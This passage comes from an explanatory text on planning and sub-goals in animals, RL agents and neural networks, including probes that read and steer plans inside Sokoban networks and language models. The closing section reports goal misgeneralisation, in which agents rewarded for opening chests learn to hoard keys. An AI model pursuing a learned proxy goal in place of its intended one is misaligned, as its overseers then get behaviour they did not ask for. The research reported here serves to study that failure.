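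The researchers also looked for the burst of lever presses that Keramati and Gutkin had predicted would follow a reward smaller than expected. They gave 21 rats doses of 1 milligram for an hour, then cut the dose to an eighth of that. As predicted, the first two intervals between doses after the cut were shorter than the later ones. This counts against plain feedback models, but it doesn't show that the set point moves, because the original model predicted the same burst with a fixed set point.

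An experiment with electric shocks bears more directly on that question. When each dose came with a shock, both groups of rats cut back sharply. Once the shocks stopped, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within 45 minutes, while the one-hour rats still took less after three sessions. In the simulation, persisting despite punishment came from planning, though it can look like a habit that has escaped control. The agents with a raised set point needed the drug enough to risk an occasional press, so they discovered that the shocks had ended.

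Dopamine recordings offer some independent support. Rats tend to take another dose when dopamine in the nucleus accumbens falls a certain amount below the level they have been maintaining, and they maintain a considerably higher level after their intake has escalated. But a strong enough bonus could also raise that level. Tolerance and withdrawal are better evidence of a moved set point. *The traps of adaptation* (2023) explains that, in theories of this kind, a dose that once caused euphoria becomes too small to do so, and abstinence, which used to have no effect, becomes unpleasant.

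### Telling the faults apart

A biased estimate, an added reward and a moved set point can all make an agent overeat by the same amount. If the simple agent ends a meal four units above its original set point, the food may have had a bonus of 9, or the set point may have risen by four. Or the agent may have started four units short and estimated its intake by taste because its body had not yet registered the food. If each bite tasted like one unit but supplied two, it would have taken four bites and absorbed eight units.

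An experimenter could wait until the body had registered the meal and the level had dropped to two units above the original set point, then offer more food.

| Fault | Offered the food it overate | Offered plain food | Does further experience correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased estimate | refuses | refuses | yes, if the real effect reaches the learner |
| Added reward | eats | refuses | no |
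| Moved set point | eats | eats | no |

The test requires measuring the internal level and the original set point separately, which is feasible for sodium or temperature but much harder for cocaine. An experimenter using the test would also mistake an agent that reads its own level four units too low for one whose set point has moved. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to record the internal signal.

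Other needs can also confuse the comparison. Yoshida and colleagues describe recent evidence that hunger alters social, parental and self-protective behaviour as an "intriguing challenge" to the theory. They speculate that the theory can treat these effects as several needs competing for control. In the drive formula, hunger can reduce the reward for meeting another need, so a hungry animal might neglect its young even if its regulation has no fault. But the formula needs a set point for parental care, and it isn't obvious how to measure one.

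Some evidence suggests that the brain handles estimates and bonuses separately. Grove, Hakimi and colleagues stimulated dopamine fibres in the front part of the amygdala 20 seconds after mice had licked a calorie-free drink. The mice came to prefer its flavour but did not eat more. In effect, the researchers had biased the estimate by faking the late signal. When they stimulated the fibres that run to the nucleus accumbens, the mice ate and drank more but did not come to prefer the flavour, which is roughly how a bonus should work. Neither result corresponds exactly to a term in the model.

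Only the biased estimate produces an error that the agent can learn from, because the food's effect differs from what the agent predicted. But the agent must also be able to tell foods apart. If a nourishing drink and a calorie-free one taste identical, the estimate will settle between them and be wrong about both. An agent with an added reward has no error to correct, because the food has the effect the agent predicted, and more practice only makes the agent better at finding that food. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward can be correct throughout training and the learner can still acquire the wrong goal.

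Learning can hide a raised set point without lowering it. In one experiment, rats whose cocaine intake had escalated spent ten days with a lever that no longer delivered the drug, and they gradually stopped pressing it, even after a free dose. In the simulation, the agents had learned that the lever didn't work, but their set point was still high. The model predicts that rats given a working lever again would return to their escalated intake within a single six-hour session.

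## Two rooms and a doorway: how a planner chooses sub-goals

An animal or robot that accurately senses its needs still has to reach what it needs, which may be many steps away. If a planner picks a suitable place partway as a sub-goal, it can avoid comparing most of the possible routes.

Two square rooms of nine cells each stand side by side, joined by a single doorway cell in the middle of the wall between them. A robot starts in the top left corner of the left-hand room, facing the other room. At each step it can turn left, turn right or move forward one cell. It must reach its charger in the bottom right corner of the right-hand room and end up facing the same way as it started. The shortest route takes 12 steps, and the first six bring it to the doorway.

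### What a sub-goal saves, and what a bad one costs

With three choices at each of 12 steps, the robot has 3¹² = 531,441 sequences to compare. If it first plans a route to the doorway and then a route from there to the charger, it compares 3⁶ = 729 sequences for each half, or 1,458 in total. It gives up nothing by planning this way, because every route between the rooms passes through the doorway. The robot always reaches the doorway facing the other room, so it can plan the second half from a known position.

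If the robot instead aims for the bottom left corner of its own room, it can get there in three steps, but the charger is then 13 steps away.

| Sub-goal | Sequences to compare | Steps in the route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 531,441 | 12 |
| Doorway | 1,458 | 12 |
| Bottom left corner | 1,594,350 | 16 |

Using the corner as a sub-goal makes the search three times as large as using no sub-goal, and it also makes the route longer. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, found a similar pattern in a simulated world of four rooms. An agent with ready-made routines for reaching the doorways learned the shortest route to a goal much faster than an agent without routines. An agent with routines for reaching the corners learned much more slowly than either.

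How much work a sub-goal saves depends on how the planner searches. The robot's world has 19 cells and four directions to face, so a planner that remembered every situation it had considered would examine at most 76. Sub-goals matter most when a world is too large for that kind of memory. At the other extreme, a planner might wander at random until it reaches the goal. Correa, Ho and colleagues showed in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023) that a sub-goal in an open grid makes such a search longer, because the planner would often have reached the goal without passing through the sub-goal.

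### Options

Once a planner has a sub-goal, it can store a way of reaching that sub-goal and treat the whole trip as one choice. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call this an option and define it by the situations in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a condition for stopping. The robot's doorway option can start anywhere in the left-hand room, follows the shortest path to the doorway, and stops on arrival. A single step also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step, so a planner can use the same method to choose between single steps and longer trips.

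Options speed up planning because they pass information across several steps at once. One common method calculates the value of each situation in repeated rounds, starting from the goal. If the robot considers only single steps, values spread outwards from the charger by one step per round, and the robot's starting position gets a value after 12 rounds. With the doorway option, the starting position gets a value after seven rounds, because values take six rounds to reach the doorway and the option covers the remaining steps in one.

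Sutton and colleagues showed this in a grid of four rooms. When the goal was in a doorway, two rounds of planning with doorway options gave every cell an accurate value, while two rounds with single steps left most cells at zero. When the goal was in the middle of a room, doorway options alone could not reach it, so the planner used single steps near the goal and the options for the rest of the journey.

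They also let a planner abandon an option partway if another choice now has a higher value. Without this check, a robot would keep heading for the doorway even if someone had moved the charger into the room the robot was already in. Some trained agents do keep pursuing a sub-goal after it has stopped being useful.

Adding options can slow planning down, because each one is another alternative to consider. Sutton and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened.

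### Finding the doorway

So far the designer has told the robot that the doorway matters. A planner with a map can find this out for itself by looking for bottlenecks, the places that many routes have to pass through. It takes every pair of places, finds the shortest routes between them, and counts how often each other place lies on them. If a pair has several equally short routes, each counts as an equal fraction of one route. Mathematicians call this count betweenness.

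The two rooms have 18 cells in total, which make 153 pairs. In 81 of these pairs, the cells are in different rooms and every route between them passes through the doorway, so the doorway scores 81. This count considers only the cells the robot crosses, not its turns. The corners furthest from the doorway score about 1.3. The cells on either side of the doorway each score 77 and would make almost equally good sub-goals. A planner that took the three highest-scoring cells would choose three neighbouring cells, so some methods accept only a place that scores higher than its neighbours.

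Counting routes this way means solving every task in the world to make one task easier. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the size of the world, since 1,000 cells make 499,500 pairs. A planner can estimate the scores from a sample of trips or from small regions of the map, but even then the effort is worthwhile only if the planner will use the sub-goals many times.

Solway and colleagues take another approach, suggesting that the best way to divide up a world is the one that makes the whole set of tasks easiest to learn. Suppose the robot has to learn routes from its starting corner to each of the nine cells in the other room. Without a doorway routine, it has to find the six steps to the doorway separately for each goal, which takes 54 correct choices. With one, it finds those six steps once and then chooses the routine once for each goal, for a total of 15 choices.

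A routine also adds an alternative wherever the robot could start it, which makes the robot less likely to choose correctly by chance. The corner routines slowed learning because they added alternatives and saved few choices. To compare divisions, Solway and colleagues calculate the probability that an agent would behave correctly on every task if it filled in its choices at random. They prove that the division with the highest probability also needs the fewest attempts on average, as measured by the geometric mean. In the four-room world, this division separates the rooms at the doorways.

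In this account, which sub-goals are useful depends on the tasks the agent will face. If the robot never had to leave its own room, the doorway would still join the rooms, but a routine for reaching it would be little use.

### How people divide a task

Solway and colleagues tested whether people find the same divisions. In their first experiment, 40 people learned the layout of a town with ten locations, without seeing a map, by practising which ones were next to each other. The town had two halves joined by a pair of locations, but every location had exactly three neighbours, so none stood out by its number of neighbours. Before making deliveries, people chose a site for a bus stop that they could later reach from anywhere. After adjusting for chance, their first choice was one of the joining pair 4.4 times as often as one of the other locations.

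The bus stop may have prompted people to look for a central place, so two further experiments left it out. In one, ten people named locations on the shortest route between two points, in any order, and tended to name the bottleneck first. In the other, 21 people judged whether a given location was on the shortest route, and their correct answers were faster when the location was at the bottleneck.

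The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three positions without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The best division has three regions, one for each position of the largest disc. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one crossing a single boundary between regions and one crossing two. Of 35 people, 17 usually took the solution with one crossing and seven usually took the other.

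These results suggest that people plan between regions first and fill in the steps later. They are weaker evidence about how people choose the regions, because the towns had such obvious bottlenecks that most theories predict the same answer. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* reproduces the second experiment with a different model, which groups places so that there are many connections within each group and few between groups.

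Correa and colleagues therefore used less obvious layouts. In their theory, people choose sub-goals that keep both routes and planning short:

value of a set of sub-goals = average over tasks of −(steps in the route + time spent planning it)

If comparing one sequence takes as much effort as one step, the robot's trip takes 1,470 units of effort with the doorway as a sub-goal and 531,453 without it. A planner might also accept a small detour through a familiar place if it saves enough planning, as when someone walks from work to the post office by way of a café they know.

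The researchers compared theories on all 11,117 ways of connecting eight places, then tested people on 30 of these layouts. The 806 participants whose data they kept each made 30 trips. During a trip, participants saw only the connections from their current location, but they could look at the full map between trips. They then answered two versions of a question about which places they would use as sub-goals on ten trips, and said which single place they would choose for teleportation.

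Among theories that define a best set of sub-goals, the planning-cost theory predicted people's answers best when it assumed a search that tries all short routes before longer ones and remembers only the current route. Simple betweenness predicted them even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like betweenness as a shortcut, since its predictions are similar to the planning-cost theory's and it takes less computation. But people are unlikely to work out every shortest route. The experiment also included extra trips that helped rule out the simplest alternative, that people chose the places they had visited most.

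The study measured what people said more than how they planned. When a trip had several equally short routes, the route people took matched the sub-goal they later named 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent expected by chance. The instructions also suggested that setting sub-goals might help. The results are therefore better evidence of which sub-goals people prefer than of how often they use them.

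### One level that sets targets for another

A robot that sees through a camera will find it harder to get a map and work out the shortest routes. Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains a high level to choose targets and a low level to reach them. In the two rooms, the high level would set the doorway as a target, and the low level would turn and move the robot to get there. The high level learns from whether its targets lead to reward, so it can find useful ones without a map.

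The two levels interfere with each other while they learn. If the low level is still clumsy, the robot may end up in a corner when its target was the doorway. The high level could then learn that aiming for the doorway leads to corners, which will be wrong once the low level improves. A method called HIRO, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), changes the recorded target to one that fits what the low level actually did. According to the textbook, agents also often learn several options that behave almost identically. Giving the agent a small penalty each time it ends an option can help, because it favours longer and more distinct options.

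In their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent can always achieve the best possible behaviour with single steps. An agent limited to ready-made skills may fall short, for example when its door-opening skill fails on a door that sticks. Skills help it learn faster, but that benefit has to outweigh the effort of finding them.

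A sub-goal can also be too specific. If each room had a lamp, "at the doorway with both lamps on" would be one of four versions of being at the doorway, and each extra lamp would double that number. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) presents a method that defines each sub-goal by the few features that matter, such as position, so one option covers all the versions. The method sped up exploration in three image-based worlds, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

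Other recent systems plan at both levels using learned world models. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), one model predicts the effects of single movements and another the effects of longer stretches. The high-level planner searches for a sequence of stretches that ends close to a picture of the goal. The state predicted at the end of the first stretch becomes the low-level planner's target, and both levels plan again as new images arrive.

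A real robot arm used this method to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, given only a picture of the result. It succeeded in 70 per cent of 50 trials with a cup and 60 per cent of 50 with a box. The same low-level planner on its own never succeeded. It favoured movements that immediately made the scene look more like the goal, but the arm first has to move away from its final position to fetch the object. The same problem can arise in the two rooms. If the charger were directly behind the wall, a robot that always moved closer to the charger would get stuck against the wall and never reach the doorway.

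Adding a high level can also make planning worse. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added one to a smaller system without changing its low-level planner. The task was to push a T-shaped block into a given position, with goals 50 or 75 steps away.

| How the planner got its sub-goals | Success at 50 steps | Success at 75 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No sub-goals | 52.7% | 18.0% |
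| Unrestricted search | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Search near recorded movements, revised along the way | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Search near recorded movements, fixed at the start | 64.0% | 22.0% |
| Correct sub-goals from a recording | 73.3% | not reported |

The low level did well when it received correct sub-goals, so the problem was mainly the search for them. That search scored a plan only by how close its predicted end was to the goal. It found plans that were predicted to end almost exactly at the goal but had a first sub-goal that was blurred or out of reach. Keeping the search close to movements in the training data made the sub-goals more realistic.

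Sub-goals can still help a planner, even though the high level failed here. A larger system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* raised success on the same kind of task from 17 to 61 per cent at 75 steps. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) replaces the repeated high-level search with a small trained network. The network uses the current state, the goal and the steps remaining to guide the high-level model to a sub-goal. The low level still plans its own movements.

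### Reaching a distant goal without chosen sub-goals

All these methods assume that an agent needs sub-goals, whether it finds them itself or a designer supplies them. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, tested an agent with no sub-goals of either kind. They gave a simulated robot arm a single target state, such as a block in the other bin, and had it aim for that state on every trial, without rewards, demonstrations or easier targets.

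The arm learned to move its hand, then to push the block, and then to pick it up and carry it, before it ever put the block in the right place. Its first success came after an average of 9,329 trials, compared with 3,197 for placing a lid on a box and 15,895 for putting a peg in a hole. Random movement never succeeded at any of these tasks in 600,000 trials. The agent also did better than a version that practised on goals chosen by people, ranging from easy to hard. Another method, which proposed sub-goals halfway to the target, rarely succeeded at anything except the simplest task, a maze.

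Although the agent collected all its experience while aiming for the hard goal, it was also trained to reach many other states. When the researchers trained it on the hard goal alone, it did worse.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, explain how the intermediate skills arise. The agent learns a list of numbers, ψ(s), for each state s, and training makes the lists more alike for states that tend to follow one another. Under an assumption about how well this training works, they prove that the agent acts as if it were maximising a reward for visiting states that resemble the goal g:

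ψ(s₀)·ψ(g) + γψ(s₁)·ψ(g) + γ²ψ(s₂)·ψ(g) + …

Each product measures how closely a state's list matches the goal's, and γ discounts later states as before.

If the robot in the two rooms learned this way, every cell would resemble the charger's cell at first, because the robot would not yet have learned to tell them apart. As it moved around the left-hand room without finding the charger, the cells it visited would lose this resemblance. The doorway and the room beyond would then look more promising, so the robot would go there. Once it reached the charger, the cells along its route would come to resemble the charger's cell, and it would follow that route again.

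The researchers checked this by changing the lists directly. In a maze of four rooms, they gave one patch of floor the same list as the goal. The agent often visited the patch, and frequently detoured through it even on trips that reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's list, the agent avoided that room and found other ways to the goal. A simple version that used a table of lists instead of a neural network also learned the Tower of Hanoi. When they replaced the lists with a separate number for each pair of states, learning required about 100 times as much experience.

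An agent of this kind would pass through the doorway because the doorway resembles the goal, not because of where it leads, so it would not have chosen the doorway as a sub-goal in the sense used so far. The detours support this reading, since a planner would have no reason to visit a patch that brought it no closer to the goal. Useful intermediate behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system has sub-goals. A network trained without sub-goals might still come to represent them, but we would have to look inside it to find out.

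## Plans and sub-goals found inside trained networks

In Sokoban, a puzzle video game, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained neural networks to play Sokoban from reward alone, without building in a model of the game, a search procedure or sub-goals. The networks still played as though they planned. For instance, they solved more puzzles when they had extra time before their first move.

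A large set of learned reactions might produce the same play as planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of this kind to find out whether it planned. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses that evaluation to choose how to act.

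### Reading intended moves from the network

The board was an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The network gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing it off again, gained 10 for finishing the puzzle and lost 0.01 at every step. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3 per cent of puzzles not used in training.

The network has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. Each run is called a tick. Every layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the board, so the network's memory has the same layout as the board. These numbers are activations, which change as the network runs, while its weights stay fixed after training.

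Bush and colleagues read the activations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained separately from the network to predict a label from its activations. Each probe took the 32 numbers for one square and calculated a weighted sum for each possible label. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. The labels were up, down, left, right and never. They depended on the rest of the game, so the researchers could only assign them once it was over.

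Most squares have the label "never", and a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and seldom gives that label wrongly. Averaged over the five labels, with 1 as a perfect score, the results for the second layer were:

| What the probe read | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
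|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations for that square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| The square and its eight neighbours | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations for all nine squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Probes that read the board served as a check that the probes reading the network's activations were not computing the moves themselves. Including neighbouring squares in the input helped the board probes a lot but the activation probes only a little. The network evidently stores the planned moves for a square at that square's own position.

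Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stored a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Probes that read a whole layer predicted the action several steps ahead only a little better than probes that read the board. The plan therefore resembles a map with arrows more than a list of moves.

The Sokoban probes' task was easier than that of Rajcic and Søgaard's classifier of raw weights, because the probes used the activations of a single network to predict labels that the researchers had picked in advance.

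### How a route takes shape

Arrows drawn on every square where the probe finds an intended push usually form routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few ticks, the routes grow several at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.

The network also revises its routes. In one puzzle, the arrows first took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box. A few ticks later, they followed a longer route. In other puzzles, two boxes at first had routes to the same target, and then one route switched to a free target. When the researchers put a wall across a planned route, a new route formed. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the network sometimes kept the old one. Routes formed even when the researchers removed the agent from the board, so that nothing could move.

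Bush and colleagues tested the effect of extra time by making the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more ticks. Over those ticks, the probes became more accurate at predicting the agent's later moves. The network began to benefit from extra time early in training, at about the stage when probes could first read its plans well.

In one set of puzzles, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and there is another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a point but seals the corridor, so the agent has to push the box out of the way instead. To solve at least half of these puzzles, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, two extra steps when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen. This fits a route that grows backwards from the far end and affects the first move only when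 it reaches the mouth.

Pushing the box aside is a sub-goal because its only use is to open the way to the second box. The push earns no points and gives up one that was available immediately.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a similar network and found that its plan predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Giving the network six extra computation steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in puzzles that it could solve only with the extra time.

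This network had also learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle before a move it could not undo, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers gave standing still a smaller penalty than walking, the network spent more of this extra time standing still.

### Changing the plan

A probe can show that a network's activations contain information, but the network may not use it. A thermometer beside a radiator predicts whether the heating is on, but warming the thermometer by hand does not affect the heating. To find out whether the arrows control the agent, researchers have to change them and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

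For each label, a trained probe has a list of 32 weights, w. Bush and colleagues added this list to the activations g at a chosen square:

g ← g + w

This pushes the network towards representing that label there. The researchers built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without this intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added "never" to the squares of the short route and, at one square, added the direction that began the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

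The agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer the researchers changed, compared with 28 to 34 per cent when they used random lists of similar size. Changing a box's route worked in 56, 73 and 81 per cent of cases in the first, second and third layers, compared with 32, 31 and 4 per cent with random lists. The probes also showed that the arrows now followed the long route, so the change had altered the plan as well as the next move.

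The same method could improve the agent's play. Without extra time, the agent solved none of another 200 corridor puzzles. Adding a single arrow, either into the corridor or pointing the first box out of the way, let it solve some of them.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more demanding test in 2024. They used difficult standard puzzles, where changing plans is often a mistake, and also probed for the next box the agent would move and the next target it would fill.

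| What the probe predicted | F1 score | Changes that had the intended effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case figure for boxes counts a success if any of the three other directions worked, because the changes often failed when the new push would have trapped the box. The network seems to be guided by the routes of the boxes rather than by the next box or the next target, although both look like obvious sub-goals. The probe could predict the next box fairly well, but changing that information hardly affected what the agent did. An observer can work out from the routes which box comes next.

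The figures for the agent's own moves are far lower than those Bush and colleagues reported. The puzzles probably account for much of the difference. Bush and colleagues used puzzles that always offered a workable second route, and they blocked the first route at every step. In the harder puzzles, the agent usually returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped interfering.

### The weights that extend a route

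In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how the network builds its routes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59 held routes. For example, one channel had high values on squares from which a box would move down.

They then erased what these channels carried over from one step to the next, which reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also did this to 37 randomly chosen route channels, which reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

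Directly changing the channels controlled the agent better than changing activations through the earlier probes. For box channels, the success rate was 86.3 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for the probe. For agent channels, it was 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probe. The probes had given weight to channels that merely tended to be active at the same time as the route channels.

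The network's weights build a route in several stages. Some weights raise the values in the route channels next to boxes, targets and the agent. Others copy a high value to the next square along, so a route that runs right grows by one square rightward from a box or leftward from a target. The weights for going straight on are larger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which stop the route. If the route has reached a dead end, the same copying weights spread the negative values back along it and erase it.

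If two routes leave the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this, both routes stayed active. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer wall. When the researchers multiplied the copying weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 board.

The copying weights represent where each push would move a box, which is part of a world model. The network learned these weights from reward alone.

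### Planning or a learned shortcut

This evidence could also fit a network that has learned shortcuts that happen to suit Sokoban. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, if searching means generating several plans, predicting how well each would turn out and choosing the best. They could not find a value for each plan in the activations. Extra time also did not help most in the puzzles where a standard search program has to examine the most positions.

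The later work also supports the sceptic. The network prefers short routes, but the route channels don't record length. The network chooses a shorter route because its two ends meet first. If routes grew by one square from each end per tick, a six-square route would be complete after three ticks and could then suppress a ten-square route, which would need five. When two routes were equally good, the network chose down over right because the weights for down were larger.

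The network's layout also suits the task, since it has a place for each square and its weights act on neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues found signs of the same planning in a network that ran through its layers only once per move, and in a standard image-processing network with no memory between moves. They also have preliminary results from a simple version of Pac-Man. All of these games take place on a grid, and the results don't show whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a world without a grid.

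But the sceptical account works only if "shortcut" is defined broadly. The network coped with extra boxes, new walls and a much larger board, and it did better with more time. None of this should have happened if it had simply stored a reaction to each familiar pattern. It predicts where pushes lead and discards routes that fail. It may not compare finished plans, but a system can find and pursue a sub-goal without doing so, as this network does when it pushes a box away from a target to open a corridor.

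### Sub-goals in a model trained to imitate

The Sokoban network learned from rewards for its moves. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues found sub-goals in sequence models that had only learned to predict what other agents would do. A sequence model predicts each item in a series from the items before it, as language models do with text.

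The models imitated agents that had to visit coloured squares in a set order. In one world, the agents moved around a 7-by-7 grid with eight colours. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints crossed a floor with four colours. The models received recordings of what the agents observed and did, without rewards or any indication of the order.

A probe could nevertheless read from the activations which sub-goal the agent was pursuing. In the grid world, where each sub-goal was one of four pairs of colours, its accuracy rose from about 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent around the middle layers. The probe's estimates became more confident as an agent's moves revealed where it was going. Working out an agent's destination helps a model predict the agent's next step, so at this stage the sub-goals belonged to the agents in the recordings.

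The researchers then turned these predictions into control. They took the list of activations e partway through the network and changed it at every step:

e ← e + Ue

The researchers trained a separate table of numbers, U, for each sub-goal. With one table in place, the model produced the actions of an agent heading for the corresponding colour or pair. By switching tables in the right order, the researchers got the model to complete tasks that were longer than any in the recordings and that combined the sub-goals in new orders. Changing the activations near the middle of the network worked best.

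So far, people had labelled the sub-goals. In the next experiment, a second network learned to produce the tables itself. It read the first network's activations over a whole recording, including the part still to come, and generated a code z for a table at each step. A switch β, between 0 and 1, determined how much of a newly proposed code z′ to adopt:

zₜ = βz′ₜ + (1 − β)zₜ₋₁

Training rewarded the second network for making the first network's predictions more accurate and penalised it for codes that carried a lot of information. The training included no signal marking when a sub-goal ended, but the switch learned to stay close to 0, which kept the old code, and to jump to nearly 1 when the recorded agent turned to a new sub-goal. Each code and its stopping point worked much like one of Sutton and colleagues' options.

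This depended on leaving the first network unchanged. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, in most cases the switch operated only once, at the start.

They also checked whether a code acted as a sub-goal in new situations. Inserting the code for a colour partway through a journey raised the robot's chance of reaching that colour from 23 to 36 per cent. Inserting a code to make the robot visit two colours in an order absent from the recordings raised the success rate from 10 to 24 per cent. The codes therefore affected the robot's behaviour, but most attempts still failed.

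### Learning by choosing sub-goals

The codes were more useful for learning. The hardest grid task required visiting twelve colours (six pairs) in order, while the recordings covered three pairs at a time. The agent earned a single point at the end, and a wrong colour ended the attempt.

Ordinary reinforcement learning varies one action at a time. Even starting from the trained sequence model, it completed the whole task only about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from. In the researchers' method, internal reinforcement learning, the learner chooses a code instead of individual actions, and the code stays in force until the switch signals a change. An agent that picked one of the four pairs at random six times, and always reached the pair it picked, would get the order right once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts, more than 200 times as often.

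Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both worlds, while every alternative failed to learn within a million attempts. The alternatives included an earlier method for finding sub-goals in recordings and a version of the new method that changed its code at every step. That version had some early successes but did not build on them, which suggests that a lasting sub-goal also makes it easier to learn which choice led to the reward.

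The researchers caution that these were controlled experiments. They built the tasks out of sub-goals, so there was a clear structure to find. Writing a program or running an errand may not divide so neatly into sub-goals. In addition, the sequence model supplies only the skill of reaching a colour, while a second network chooses which colour comes next.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The evidence from language models is narrower. Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the company's model Claude as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the model already represented the word "rabbit" internally at the break between the lines, and it wrote the second line to end with that word.

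The researchers also changed the representation of the rhyme word. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), this altered both the final word and the words that led up to it. The effect on the earlier words is the stronger evidence of planning, because if "rabbit" had only been a forecast of how the line would end, replacing it should not have made the model write a different line. The rhyme word was an intermediate target, and the model wrote the rest of the line to reach it.

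*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains why a probe could not have established this. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens even though the model has no need to plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that is compatible with planning, which a probe can detect, from a place in the network that controls what comes next. It searches for such a place using activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes accordingly.

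Other work has used probes and found that models look only a short way ahead. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models on generating random samples. Their activations predicted future tokens, but much less well with each token further ahead. The predictions improved as the models' own output built up, until they explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. This improvement could mean that the models had settled into a plan, or that their output had become regular and therefore easy to predict.

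*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models while they wrote out their reasoning step by step and also found a short planning horizon. These models can write a plan down and read it back, so they have less need to hold the whole plan in their activations. Their success at a long task is therefore poor evidence that they formed a long plan internally.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* claims that internal planning appears as models grow. So far, though, the most detailed evidence comes from the Sokoban network, which has about 1.3 million weights and plans dozens of moves ahead. In language models, the clearest causal evidence is still of a plan for a single line of verse.

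## Agents that kept collecting keys: when a means becomes an end

The Sokoban network pushed a box away from a target because this opened the way to another box. Without a second box, the push would be pointless. Some trained agents keep pursuing a means even where it no longer leads to anything. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) described what became a standard example, in which agents earned reward only for opening chests but learned to hoard keys.

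### Scarce keys and plentiful keys

The agents played a video game set in a maze of keys and chests. An agent picks up any key it comes across. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up one key. The agent is rewarded for opening chests but not for collecting keys. Barnett suggested the game in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built it from an existing set of games. Each level has a newly generated layout, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and learned by PPO, the same trial-and-error method by which Yoshida's simulated animals learned to walk to their food.

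During training, the mazes held twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The rules and the reward stayed the same, but half the keys were now useless.

The agents still navigated the mazes competently, but they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some occasionally spent the rest of the level trying to reach the row of collected keys that the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

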